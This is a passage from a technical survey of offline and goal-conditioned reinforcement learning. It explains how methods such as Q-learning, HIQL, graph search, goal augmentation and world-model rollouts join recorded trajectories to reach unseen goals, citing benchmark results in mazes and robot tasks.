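Many studies had tested stitching on the maze tasks in D4RL, a standard collection of offline datasets. Ghugare and colleagues found that most of the start–goal pairs in these tests already occurred in the training data. The recorded agent also tended to move in the same direction in a given part of the maze, so a network could choose actions without using the goal.

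They therefore collected new datasets in the same mazes, which came in three sizes. The agent was either a ball or a simulated four-legged "ant". Each collecting policy travelled in varied directions within its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The tests paired a start in one region with a goal in another.

Two supervised methods, the Decision Transformer and RvS, did poorly on the unseen pairs after training on these datasets. RvS is a simpler network that receives only the current state and the goal. Temporal goal augmentation, which adds goals taken from neighbouring trajectories, improved RvS on five of the six tasks, so the data contained usable information about routes between regions.

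In the ball mazes, increasing the Decision Transformer's dataset tenfold, to 10 million steps, hardly improved its success on unseen pairs, as the five-state example predicts. Adding layers to the network had no effect. This second result is less general, because it covers one architecture trained to imitate actions, and other experiments have found that larger networks help.

### How temporal-difference learning joins trajectories

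Q-learning can solve the five-state example. Let the goal be state 4, with a reward of 1 on arrival and a discount factor of 0.9. The recorded step from 3 to 4 gives going right from state 3 a value of 1, while going up has a value of 0. The recorded step from 2 to 3 then gives

$$Q(2,\text{up}) = 0.9\times\max\{Q(3,\text{right}),\,Q(3,\text{up})\} = 0.9\times\max\{1,0\}=0.9.$$

Value has passed from one trajectory to the other through the state they share. An agent that always chooses the action with the highest value goes up from state 2 and right from state 3, a route that no data-collecting policy took.

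This works only if the agent also learns from the step between states 2 and 3 with state 4 as the goal, even though that trajectory never reached state 4. Hindsight relabelling within a trajectory would not create this example, so some substitute goals must come from elsewhere. The deep Q-network that Bortkiewicz and colleagues tested took half its substitute goals from later in the same trajectory and half from random states.

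The update must also use actions other than the one the recorded agent took next. In the data, the agent always takes "up" after stepping from state 2 to state 3, so an update using only that action would pass back a value of 0. Averaging over all the actions recorded in state 3 would pass back 0.45, which is enough to identify the route.

### Where trajectories do not meet

In the example, both trajectories contain exactly the same state. This almost never happens with a robot, because its state includes positions, velocities and joint angles, which would all have to match. Bortkiewicz and colleagues compare an ant crawling on a sheet of paper, whose path often crosses itself, with a fly in an empty room, whose path rarely does. Without exact crossings, value passes between trajectories only if the network assigns similar values to nearby states. Stitching then depends on generalisation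 and can fail when nearby states are not equivalent, such as two points on opposite sides of a wall.

Accurate values may still not be enough. In *Using Non-Expert Data to Robustify Imitation Learning via Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Scalise and colleagues (2025) studied robots that manipulate objects. They started with IDQL, which samples several actions from a cloned policy and picks the one with the highest Q-value. The Q-values were fairly accurate close to the data, but the policy proposed such a narrow range of actions that the best action was often not among them. The researchers widened the range by making the policy respond similarly to nearby states.

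Long routes add another difficulty because estimation errors can build up over more steps and the signal becomes weaker. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.99, a goal 1,000 steps away is worth about 0.00004, and a ten-step detour changes this by only about 0.000004. A network's errors can easily be larger than that. Raising the discount factor preserves more of both the signal and the error.

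A joined route may also pass through unfamiliar states. In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' grid, agents trained on moving boxes between adjacent quarters and then had to move them to the diagonally opposite quarter. With one box, the deep Q-network succeeded almost every time, while two Monte Carlo methods did much worse than in training. The Q-network's success rate fell as the number of boxes increased, reaching 0% with four. A safe solution is to move every box to an adjacent quarter before moving any on to the goal. If the agent carries one box ahead too early, the boxes form an arrangement that never occurred in training.

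The same researchers found that Monte Carlo methods can also stitch when the test involves only familiar states. During training, one of three boxes was already in place and the agent had to move the other two. The test required it to move all three. Most of the Monte Carlo methods had only a small gap between training and test success, though TD learning usually had a slight advantage. These methods have no explicit mechanism for stitching, so the researchers think it probably arises from how the network represents states and goals.

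Larger value networks reduced the gap for both kinds of method, in some cases by more than switching from Monte Carlo to TD learning did. This does not necessarily contradict the finding that deeper transformers gave no benefit, because Ghugare and colleagues' transformer imitated actions from a fixed dataset, whereas these networks estimated values and learned online from 500 million steps. Bortkiewicz and colleagues varied network size only in the three-box experiment, so they did not test whether a larger network would solve the diagonal task with four boxes.

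### Long routes in OGBench

Park and colleagues' OGBench benchmark tests offline goal-conditioned methods on a larger scale. It has 85 datasets in eight types of environment, including robot arms, a drawing program and mazes for a moving point, an ant or a humanoid. For each task, the agent has to reach five goals from set starting states, with small random variations.

The maze environments come with several kinds of dataset. In the "navigate" datasets, the recorded agent travels through the maze from one random goal to the next. In the "stitch" datasets, no trajectory covers more than four cells, and a test route may require joining as many as eight trajectories. Comparing the two kinds in the same maze helps separate the difficulty of stitching from the difficulty of a long route.

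Park and colleagues tested six methods, and the table below gives the percentage of successful trials for five of them. GCIQL is a goal-conditioned version of IQL. CRL learns Monte Carlo values by contrasting states that follow an action with states drawn at random. QRL learns distances between states. HIQL estimates values with TD learning and has two policies, one that picks a nearby subgoal and one that moves towards it.

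| Maze and dataset | Cloning | GCIQL | CRL | QRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point, medium, stitch | 23 | 21 | 0 | 80 | 74 |
| Point, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Ant, medium, stitch | 45 | 29 | 53 | 59 | 94 |
| Ant, large, stitch | 3 | 7 | 11 | 18 | 67 |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Ant, giant, navigate | 0 | 0 | 16 | 14 | 65 |
| Humanoid, giant, stitch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

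HIQL's results show both the strengths and the limits of TD learning. It was the best method in the ant mazes and reached a 67% success rate in the large one by joining short trajectories. In the giant ant maze it reached 65% with long trajectories but only 2% with short ones. GCIQL failed there with both kinds of data, so the length of the route alone was enough to make it fail. TD learning also does not guarantee better stitching than imitation, since GCIQL did worse than cloning in the medium ant maze. Park and colleagues suggest that HIQL does well because its two policies each have a simpler task and therefore generalise better.

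The benchmark also supports the idea that networks do some stitching without explicit training. On the robot-arm tasks, policies usually did better when their training goals came only from later in the same trajectory, even though some tests required new combinations of actions. Success also depended heavily on variety in the data. In the simplest block-moving task, policies succeeded 99% of the time when the expert's movements included a suitable amount of random noise, but only 6% of the time when they included none.

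Later work confirmed that the longest routes are hard for these methods. *Graph-Assisted Stitching for Offline Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Baek, Park and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test in the giant ant maze with short trajectories, and HIQL scored 1.0 out of 100 while GCIQL scored 0. TD learning still has advantages on other routes. *Diffusion Subgoal Planning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a planner that generates subgoals with a diffusion model. The planner beat policies without subgoals in most stitching environments, but HIQL remained better in some ant and humanoid mazes. The paper suggests this is likely because TD updates carry information about the goal from one trajectory to another.

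### Learning distances

One way to help with stitching is to build a useful property into the network's representation. QRL learns a quasimetric, a measure of distance that may differ between the outward and return journeys but always satisfies

$$d(s,g)\le d(s,w)+d(w,g)$$

for any intermediate state $w$. In the five-state example, the distances from 2 to 3 and from 3 to 4 are both one step. The network then cannot assign a distance of more than two steps from 2 to 4, although it has never seen that pair.

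QRL scored 50% in the giant point maze, where every other method scored 0, which suggests that this constraint can help a great deal. But QRL scored 0 in the giant ant maze with the same kind of data. In Bortkiewicz and colleagues' grid, replacing an ordinary distance with a quasimetric slowed learning and lowered success, possibly because every journey there takes equally long in both directions. In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) instead generate new training goals with a learned model. They note that representation methods still have problems with stability and long routes.

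### Searching a graph

Baek and colleagues combine a learned distance with an explicit search. Their method, Graph-Assisted Stitching, first uses TD learning to train a representation $\psi$ in which the straight-line distance between two states approximates the number of steps between them:

$$\lVert\psi(s)-\psi(g)\rVert \approx d^{*}(s,g).$$

It then discards states from which the recorded agent made slow or indirect progress, and groups the remaining states that are close together in this representation, including states from different trajectories. Each group becomes a node in a graph, and a link joins any two nodes within a set distance, which was 8 in the ant mazes. In the giant ant maze with short trajectories, filtering left 8% of one million states, which formed 1,966 nodes.

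When the agent receives a goal, a standard shortest-path algorithm calculates the distance from every node to that goal. The agent repeatedly picks the nearby node that gives the shortest total route, and a separately trained policy moves towards it. The learned distances need to be accurate only over short ranges, because the search adds them up along the route.

The method scored 88.3 in this maze, and HIQL scored 1.0. The search seems to account for most of the improvement, because HHILP, which uses a similar representation but trains a policy to choose subgoals, scored 0, while a version of the graph method that kept all the states still scored 75.3. With camera images instead of numerical states, the full method scored 55.8 and no other method scored above 3.6.

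Any errors in the learned distances carry over to the graph. If the representation places two sides of a wall close together, the search may plan a path through the wall. Straight-line distance is also the same in both directions, so it cannot correctly represent a one-way passage.

### Conditioning on the best value

In *Bridging Supervised and Temporal Difference Learning with Q-Conditioned Maximization*, Lei, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) try to add stitching to supervised methods without TD updates. They first train a generative model to estimate $Q^{\beta}(s,a,g)$, the discounted probability that the collecting policies reach goal $g$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. They then clone a policy $\pi(a|s,g,Q)$ that takes this value as an extra input. In training, the input is the estimate for the recorded action.

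The network also learns to predict the highest such value available for each state and goal. Its loss is

$$\big|m-\mathbf{1}[\Delta<0]\big|\,\Delta^2,\qquad \Delta=Q^{\beta}-\hat Q,$$

where $\hat Q$ is the prediction and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\Delta<0]$ equals 1 when the prediction is too high and 0 otherwise. With $m=0.99$, an underestimate costs 99 times as much as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes the prediction towards the highest value in the data. At test time, the policy receives this prediction as its input and outputs an action that fits it.

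The paper illustrates the method with an example much like the five-state one. The correct first action has a value of 1/2 and the wrong one 0, so conditioning on 1/2 selects the correct action. But 1/2 is the probability that the mixture policy reaches the goal. If the generative model learned only from goals in the same trajectory and fitted them perfectly, it would give both actions a value of 0. The method therefore still relies on the model to generalise between trajectories.

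It improved both RvS and the Decision Transformer in all of Ghugare and colleagues' ball and ant mazes. Lei and colleagues adapted it to use returns instead of goals and tested this version on six ant-maze datasets from D4RL. It scored 53 out of 100 on average, compared with 21 for the Decision Transformer and 72 for IQL, which uses TD learning. Each score is the method's best during training, so it may be optimistic. The scores also measure stitching only partly, because most start–goal pairs in the D4RL maze tests already occur in the training data.

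## Augmenting and resampling recorded trajectories

Most of the stitching methods described so far change how an agent learns or plans. Another option is to keep the learning algorithm and change the recorded examples it trains on, either by altering them (augmentation) or by changing how often each one appears (resampling). Neither needs new interaction with the environment.

An altered example is useful only if its label is still correct. In behaviour cloning, the label is the recorded action, so if augmentation turns a state, action and goal $(s,a,g)$ into $(\tilde s,\tilde a,\tilde g)$, $\tilde a$ must be a good action in $\tilde s$ for reaching $\tilde g$. If the label is a value, it must be correct for the altered state, action and goal. TD learning calculates its own labels, so it needs only a transition that the environment could produce, with the correct reward.

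### Changing the image

The simplest augmentations alter a camera image, for example by shifting it a few pixels, cropping it or changing its colours. The underlying state is the same, so the recorded action should still be correct. Training on many versions of an image discourages the network from relying on the background, the lighting or the exact camera position.

*KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such details matter, using a platform game in which one visual feature can change at a time while the physics and rewards stay fixed. PPO agents succeeded in 90% of episodes with familiar backgrounds but 42% with new ones. Colour, brightness and noise filters reduced success from 83% to 11%. Training on more varied backgrounds helped. When the test backgrounds were purple, lime and indigo, agents trained only on black lost 99% of their success rate,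 while agents trained on red, green and blue lost 19%.

In the same game, augmentation can make a label wrong. Covering random patches of the image with colour improved PPO's results in seven of the eight hardest tests, although large gaps remained. With random cropping and resizing, PPO did not learn the game at all. The researchers attribute this to the agent needing exact screen positions to judge its distance from a cliff and time its jumps. A crop can make the cliff look closer while the recorded action stays the same. Three off-policy methods with image augmentation also failed, but they differ from PPO in other ways, so they are weaker evidence for this explanation.

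### Augmentation in large robot models

Earlier studies of image augmentation used small networks and reached different conclusions about which part of the agent should receive the altered images. In *How (and How Not) to Use Data Augmentation in VLA Post-Training*, Grooten and Vanschoren (2026) studied the same question with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. They trained both models with PPO on ten simulated tabletop tasks, then tested them on 1,662 variations of those tasks with different textures, lighting, object layouts, camera positions or image noise.

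They compared two augmentations. An overlay blends the camera image with a random photograph in equal parts. A shift moves the 224-pixel image by up to 10 pixels. The table shows percentage success rates when only the critic, which estimates values, received the augmented images.

| Critic's images | π0.5, all variations | π0.5, image noise | GR00T, all variations | GR00T, camera position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
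| Unaltered | 73.9 | 40.7 | 66.0 | 39.4 |
| Overlay | 81.7 | 67.8 | 66.0 | 34.0 |
| Shift | 78.9 | 54.4 | 76.0 | 58.8 |
| Both | 75.9 | 49.3 | 69.0 | 42.3 |

Each augmentation helped most with the kind of change it resembles. Overlays helped most on noisy images, and shifts helped most when the camera position or object layout changed. The best augmentation for a model therefore depended on its main weakness.

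When the actor, which chooses actions, also received altered images, the success rate of both models fell to 0.1%. PPO limits its updates by comparing the current probability of a recorded action with its probability when the robot acted. The robot had acted on unaltered images, so altering them can change the current probability even if the policy has not changed. Grooten and Vanschoren found that PPO then clipped too many updates.

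They also froze the part of each model that processes images and language, so the critic could influence the actor only through its estimates of which actions had been better than average. Training that part might increase the benefit, but they did not test this. They ran each configuration only once, in simulation. Repeating the evaluation of a single trained model changed its average by at most 1.8 points, but this does not measure how much results would vary between training runs.

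The choice of augmentation may matter less when a model is directly trained to represent altered and unaltered images consistently. *VIGOR* (2026) trained an agent's world model this way with three very different augmentations, and all three gave strong results on unfamiliar images.

### Using symmetry

Some augmentations change the action along with the state. If a robot pushes a cup across an empty table, rotating the whole scene by 90 degrees and the push by the same angle gives another valid example. More generally, a transformation $h$ of states and actions is safe if it preserves the environment's behaviour:

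$$T(hs'|hs,ha)=T(s'|s,a),\qquad r(hs,ha)=r(s,a).$$

The optimal Q-values are then also the same, $Q^{\star}(hs,ha)=Q^{\star}(s,a)$. Weltevrede and colleagues relied on such a symmetry when they added rotated copies of the data for their simulated arm. *Multi-Group Equivariant Augmentation for Reinforcement Learning in Robot Manipulation* (2025) extends the idea to transformations that do not preserve distances. A single object can break a symmetry. If a shelf stands at one end of the table and the transformation leaves it in place, the rotated push may hit it.

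Image changes and symmetries cannot join two trajectories. In the maze, recolouring the walls or shifting the image still gives only walks from the north gate to the fountain and from the west gate to the tower. A rotation can create new pairs of starts and goals, but each is a rotated copy of a pair that one trajectory already connects. *A Study on Enhancing the Generalization Ability of Visuomotor Policies* (2025) similarly distinguishes a robot's ability to cope with new arrangements of objects from its ability to cope with changes in appearance.

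### Taking a goal from another trajectory

Ghugare and colleagues designed temporal goal augmentation to supply the missing pairs. Before training, it uses k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, to group all recorded states by distance. Then, for each training example, it does the following:

1. Draw a state $s$ and its action $a$ from a trajectory, and take a later state of that trajectory as the goal $g$.
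2. With probability 0.5, pick a random state $w$ from the same cluster as $g$. It may belong to another trajectory.
3. Pick a random state $\tilde g$ that comes after $w$ in the trajectory of $w$, and replace $g$ with it.
4. Train the policy to choose $a$ in state $s$ for the resulting goal.

The rest is ordinary behaviour cloning, and the change takes about five lines of code.

Suppose that each gate and each destination in the maze is two steps from the junction, and that one cluster contains the junction and the four cells around it. The recorded agent steps south from the north gate, and the algorithm picks the junction as the goal for that step. It then picks $w$ from the same cluster, on the walk from the west gate, and picks the tower from later in that walk as the new goal. The new example correctly teaches the agent to step south from the north gate to reach the tower. The next cell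 can get the same goal in the same way. At the junction, the walk from the west gate already shows that the agent should go east to the tower. The policy now has a correct example for every step from the north gate to the tower, although no trajectory contains that route.

The same cluster can also produce a false label. The first walk continues south from the junction towards the fountain. If the original goal is the next cell south, $w$ can be the cell east of the junction, and $\tilde g$ can again be the tower. The resulting training example teaches the agent to go south from the junction to reach the tower. Smaller clusters would prevent the error, but trajectories that pass close to each other without meeting might then never share a cluster. In the two mazes where Ghugare and colleagues varied the number of clusters, every number they tried beat cloning without augmentation.

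The augmentation improved performance on unseen tasks by up to a factor of 2.5 across ten environments. It improved RvS in five of the six ball and ant mazes, and the Decision Transformer also in five. On the four tasks with images, it improved RvS on all four and the Decision Transformer on three, although the clusters were based only on pixel-by-pixel distance. In one of these tasks, the agent had to collect two keys, but each recorded trajectory showed it collecting only one. In the ball mazes, the Decision Transformer did better with augmentation than with ten times as much data.

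### Close together but far apart

The method assumes that an action which leads towards $g$ also leads towards nearby states. Ghugare and colleagues state this as a smoothness condition,

$$\big|p(g|s,a)-p(w|s,a)\big|\le L\,\lVert g-w\rVert,$$

where $p$ is the discounted probability of reaching a state under one of the collecting policies and $L$ is a constant.

A wall can break this condition. For example, two corridors might run from west to east, separated by a wall with an opening only at the western end. A recorded agent halfway along the northern corridor steps east towards $g$. The closest state to $g$ in another trajectory is just across the wall, and that trajectory continues east along the southern corridor to $\tilde g$. The altered example trains the agent to step east to reach $\tilde g$, although the only route starts west. If the wall had no opening, no action would lead to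 $\tilde g$.

*MGDA* (Lei, Zhang and Wang, 2024) uses this kind of case to argue that a new goal must be reachable and that the recorded action must still be the best first step towards it. Picking new goals at random from the whole dataset can violate both requirements. Its method accepts $w$ only if a learned model of the environment predicts that a step from $w$ leads to $g$. The model checks recorded states and does not create new ones. On mazes designed to test stitching, the method outperformed both random goals and clusters.

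Even with perfect clusters, one application of temporal goal augmentation switches between trajectories only once. If separate trajectories lead from A to B, from B to C and from C to D, it can pair A with goal C and B with goal D, but not A with goal D. Lawson and colleagues point out this limit and generate more distant goals with a learned model instead. The longest routes in OGBench require more than one switch.

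### Choosing goals by reachability

Random goals are less of a problem for Q-learning because it recalculates the reward for the new goal and does not require the recorded action to be right. But many offline methods add a term that pulls the policy towards recorded actions. With a random goal, this term trains the policy to imitate an action that may have nothing to do with reaching that goal.

Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, sample reachable goals more often. They train a classifier to estimate from the Q-value whether a goal can be reached after a given state and action. Later states of the same trajectory are known to be reachable, but random goals may or may not be. Treating all random goals as unreachable would mislabel exactly the pairs that require stitching trajectories together, so the training loss assumes that half of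 the random goals are reachable.

If $C$ is the classifier's output, between 0 and 1, a goal gets a weight proportional to $e^{C}$, so no goal has more than $e$, or about 2.7, times the weight of another. If 10% of random goals are reachable and the classifier is perfect, the weighting raises the reachable share of sampled goals to about 23%. The weights are mild because Q-values can be too low for goals the agent could reach, and a weight of zero would stop the agent from learning about them.

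Yang and Pajarinen tested the method on simulated robot tasks with datasets that mixed expert and random trajectories. The table shows average scores without and with the weighting for TD3BC, an offline method that includes an imitation term.

| Expert share of data | Pushing an object | Rotating a block in the hand |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 28.2 / 34.2 | 32.8 / 49.4 |
| 30% | 11.8 / 30.1 | 23.2 / 27.4 |
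| 10% | 4.6 / 28.3 | 17.9 / 17.5 |

As expert data became scarcer, the gain grew in the pushing task and disappeared in the rotation task. MCQ, a different offline method, gained almost nothing on the pushing task, where it already scored 38.0 with half expert data. The classifier also depends on the Q-values it is meant to improve. If the Q-values have not carried information from one trajectory to another, a reachable goal in the second trajectory will look unreachable.

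### Choosing tasks from recorded behaviour

Some agents must pursue a new reward function at test time without further training. In one common approach, a network maps each state to $d$ features, $\phi(s)$, and a direction $z$ defines a task with reward $\phi(s)\cdot z$. The agent usually trains on directions drawn uniformly at random. Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud (2026), in *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling*, argue that the agent learns very little from most of these tasks.

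Let $\psi^{\pi}$ be the discounted sum of features that policy $\pi$ collects on average. Its expected return on task $z$ is $\psi^{\pi}\cdot z$. An agent can learn which policies are better only if their returns differ. Averaged over random tasks, the variance of returns between policies is

$$\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\lambda_i,$$

where the $\lambda_i$ measure how much $\psi^{\pi}$ varies between policies along different directions. Physics restricts what a body can do, so this variation is limited. If the sum stays the same while $d$ rises from 50 to 1,000, the variance falls to a twentieth, and errors in training can more easily hide the differences between policies.

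Bendib and colleagues instead derive training tasks from the data. They cut random segments from recorded trajectories, add up each segment's discounted features, and scale the result to length 1. Used as reward weights, this vector gives the segment a higher return than any other vector of length 1 would, although a different policy might score higher on the same task. They then fit a probability distribution to these vectors and draw training tasks from it. The segments need not show good behaviour, because they only determine which rewards the agent trains with.

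In tests with three simulated bodies and tasks such as running, jumping and flipping, this raised performance by 20% on average and gave better results in 13 of 15 comparisons. With 750 or more features, agents trained on uniform tasks nearly failed with two of the bodies, while those trained on tasks from the data remained fairly stable. Adding uniform tasks to the mix generally reduced performance. The test tasks suit the method because they reward natural movements, which are likely to appear in the data. A task that requires a rarely recorded movement may benefit less. The method can also only represent rewards that are a weighted sum of the features.

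### Building short bridges between demonstrations

Goal augmentation changes the goal but keeps the recorded action, so it works only where trajectories already meet or nearly meet. *Needlework* (Ren, Hou and Song, 2026) adds short sequences of new actions, called bridges, that lead from one recorded observation to another. A bridge can skip a detour within a demonstration, switch to a better demonstration, or lead from a failed attempt to a successful one.

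A bridge between successful demonstrations must shorten the task. If $m$ steps remain at its start, $n$ steps remain at its target and the bridge takes $\ell$ steps, it saves $m-(\ell+n)$ steps. For example, a 15-step bridge from a point with 200 steps left to one with 80 left saves 105 steps.

One network proposes eight action sequences for getting from one observation to a target observation. A second network, the verifier, predicts whether each sequence will reach the target and in how many steps. Both learn from short segments of recorded trajectories. Failed trajectories can be used too, because each segment still shows which actions lead from its first observation to its last. For the verifier, the researchers also pair each segment's actions with targets that those actions did not reach, taken from too far ahead in the same trajectory or from a different one. They use held-out trajectories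 to set the acceptance threshold so that the verifier accepts few sequences that miss their target.

This training requires no map of the environment, object positions or new robot experience. But all the successful examples come from within single trajectories, while many bridges connect two trajectories, so the verifier must generalise in much the same way as the policy it is meant to help. The researchers tested the verifier by running bridges in a simulator, and between 61% and 78% of the bridges it accepted, depending on the task, brought the arm and object within 5 cm of the target.

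Many bridges slightly miss the target demonstration, so the imitation target stops at the end of the bridge instead of continuing into the rest of the demonstration. The policy learns what follows from the demonstration's own images. The dataset also keeps the original actions, so the policy still has examples for situations that a bridge would skip.

On a real two-armed robot, the method's success rate was higher than that of the best alternative for each task, by 24 percentage points in folding a sweater and 18 points in placing a dish in a rack. Each policy had 50 trials per task, so a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 7 points. In three simulated tasks with 40 successful demonstrations of mixed quality and 150 failures, the method improved on plain cloning by 8.4 points on average. When the researchers removed the bridges but kept the other changes to how the data were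 sampled, success fell by about 6 points, so the bridges account for most of this gain. Policies trained with the method also recovered more often when they started from states in failed attempts.

Verifying the bridges raised success on the simulated task Transport from 20.4% to 53.2%, with the same number of bridges in both cases. With nearly optimal demonstrations, the method gained at most 4 points, because there were few detours to remove. Training and evaluation used the same tasks, so the results show better and more robust performance on a known task, but not whether the method can reach goals missing from the data.

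## Generating new experience with learned models

Most of the augmentation methods described so far alter part of a recorded step. A world model predicts what would follow an action that the recorded agent never took in that state, so it can generate whole trajectories that are missing from the data. These trajectories help only if the model's predictions are right in situations that its training data rarely or never covers.

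### How a rollout works

A rollout is a trajectory that a world model predicts step by step. Janner, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *When to Trust Your Model*, set out a procedure that many later methods follow:

1. Fit a model $\hat T(s'|s,a)$ to the recorded transitions by supervised learning.
2. Draw a starting state $\hat s_0$ from the recorded data.
3. For $H$ steps, let the current policy choose an action $a_t$ and draw the next state from the model, $\hat s_{t+1}\sim\hat T(\cdot|\hat s_t,a_t)$.
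4. Store the predicted steps in a separate buffer and train the policy on a mixture of real and predicted steps, using an off-policy algorithm such as SAC.

According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), there are often 5 to 20 predicted steps for every real one once the model is accurate enough.

In the maze with the fountain and the tower, a rollout can produce the trajectory missing from the data. It starts at the north gate and reaches the junction, where the policy happens to step east. The model can predict the result of that step because the recorded walk from the west gate contains it, and the rollout may then continue to the tower. In a passage that no recorded trajectory enters, the model has no data to support its predictions.

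### How errors compound

Each prediction becomes the input for the next, so errors accumulate. Suppose that a single prediction is off by at most $e$, and that the true dynamics increase the distance between two states by a factor of at most $L$ per step. The error $E_k$ after $k$ steps then satisfies

$$E_k\le L\,E_{k-1}+e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad E_H\le e\,(1+L+\dots+L^{H-1}).$$

Let $e$ be 1 cm. If $L=1$, the bound is 5 cm after 5 steps and 50 cm after 50. If $L=1.1$, it is 6 cm after 5 steps but nearly 12 metres after 50. If $L=0.9$, as in a system that settles back to the same path after a disturbance, the error never exceeds 10 cm.

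The bound assumes that the model's one-step predictions are equally accurate throughout the rollout. In practice, a rollout that drifts away from the data reaches states where the model is less accurate, and the errors grow faster. Training the policy makes this worse. For example, if the model wrongly predicts that the agent can walk through a wall to the goal, the policy will learn to walk into the wall.

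### Short rollouts and uncertainty penalties

Janner and colleagues limited the harm from model errors by keeping rollouts short. Their worst-case analysis suggested that real data was always preferable to generated data, and they could justify using the model only after adding a measured estimate of how well it generalised to new policies. With short rollouts, their method needed less real experience than earlier model-based methods and eventually matched the best model-free methods.

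A short rollout also stays close to the data. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) points out that generated data can differ more from recorded data as rollouts get longer, and it adapts the rollouts to where the model seems reliable. However, a five-step rollout cannot connect a start and a goal that are 20 steps apart, so TD learning has to join several rollouts.

*The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a problem caused by cutting rollouts short. Suppose the data cover the first ten cells of a corridor and rollouts last three steps. Only a rollout that starts in cell 10 can reach cell 13, and it gets there on its last step. The update for the step from cell 12 to cell 13 uses the estimated value of cell 13, but no training step starts in cell 13, so that estimate is never corrected. If it is too high, Q-learning carries the error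 back along the corridor, and the paper proves that such errors can spread to every state. This can happen even if the model's predictions are perfect.

Another way to limit the damage is to apply pessimism to the model. *MOPO* (2020) trains the policy on the reward

$$\tilde r(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)-\lambda\,u(s,a),$$

where $u(s,a)$ estimates how wrong the model may be and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A common choice for $u$ is the disagreement between several models trained on the same data. The paper guarantees that the resulting policy does nearly as well as any policy that stays where $u$ is small. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines this penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from fixed datasets.

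Like other forms of pessimism, the penalty discourages new behaviour. Suppose a familiar route earns 0.5, while a side passage earns 1 but requires six steps with an uncertainty of 0.2 each. With $\lambda=1$ and no discounting, the penalised return of the side passage is $1-1.2=-0.2$, so the agent keeps to the familiar route. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) instead takes a Bayesian approach with long rollouts, and proves that this has an advantage over pessimism on some problems.

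### Predicting where the agent will end up

A model can avoid long chains of predictions by predicting a distant state directly. Lawson and colleagues do this in TD-Aug, a method from October 2026 that generates new goals for behaviour cloning. It relies on the successor measure, the distribution of the states that a policy will visit:

$$M^{\pi}(X|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,\Pr(s_{k+1}\in X\,|\,s_0=s,\,a_0=a,\,\pi).$$

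An agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, then follows policy $\pi$ and stops after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. The successor measure $M^\pi(X|s,a)$ is the probability that it stops in the set of states $X$. The agent takes $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps on average, which is 500 for $\gamma=0.998$. If the reward is for reaching a goal $g$, $Q^{\pi}(s,a,g)$ is the density of this distribution at $g$ divided by $1-\gamma$. A generative model of the successor measure turns random noise into a state drawn from this distribution, and the computation does not grow with the distance to that state.

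### Why recorded futures cannot stitch

The obvious way to train a model to predict future states is to give it a recorded state and action, with a random later state from the same trajectory as the target. Because each trajectory comes from a single policy, the model learns only where each data-collecting policy went on its own.

In the five-state example, one policy goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5, and the other goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4. If the agent stays in a final state after reaching it and $\gamma=0.9$, the recorded futures for the action "up" in state 2 are state 3 with probability 0.1 and state 5 with probability 0.9, and state 4 never appears.

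The mixture policy $\beta$, which clones all the data together, goes up or right from state 3 with equal probability. Its successor measure satisfies a TD equation:

$$M^{\beta}(\cdot|s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,T(\cdot|s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T,\;a'\sim\beta}\big[M^{\beta}(\cdot|s',a')\big].$$

From state 2, this gives probabilities of 0.1 for state 3, 0.45 for state 4 and 0.45 for state 5. State 4 is now a possible outcome, although no trajectory connects it to state 2.

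The equation draws the next action $a'$ from the mixture policy, but in most of their experiments Lawson and colleagues used the next recorded action instead. The model would then still miss state 4 in this example, because the recorded agent always went up after arriving from state 2. With recorded actions, the model can combine two trajectories only if they share a step, with the same state and the same action, or if the network treats similar steps alike. Paths along a maze corridor often overlap in this way. For robot-arm tasks, the researchers drew the next actions from a learned model of the recorded behaviour, which removes the restriction.

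Plain TD training also becomes difficult over long distances. With $\gamma=0.998$, the real next state has a weight of only 0.002 in the training target, and the model's own predictions make up the rest. TD-Aug therefore combines three sources with these weights:

$$\underbrace{1-\gamma}_{\text{next state}},\qquad \underbrace{\gamma\,\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\omega}}_{\text{recorded later state}},\qquad \underbrace{\gamma\,\frac{\gamma-\omega}{1-\omega}}_{\text{model's prediction from a later state}}.$$

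The value of $\omega$ determines how far ahead the recorded states lie. With $\omega=0.99$, the weights are 0.002, 0.200 and 0.798, so about a fifth of the target comes directly from the data. Using recorded later states introduces some bias, because they still come from individual trajectories.

### Mixing real and generated goals

Once the model is ready, the rest of TD-Aug is goal-conditioned behaviour cloning. For a recorded state and action, it draws the goal from

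$$P_{\text{aug}}(\cdot|s,a)=\alpha\,M^{\beta}_{\phi}(\cdot|s,a)+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{j}\big[M^{\beta_j}(\cdot|s,a)\big].$$

Here $M^{\beta}_{\phi}$ is the learned model, $\beta_j$ are the individual policies that collected the data, and the second term stands for later states of the same trajectory. In the main experiments $\alpha=0.5$, so half of the goals are generated.

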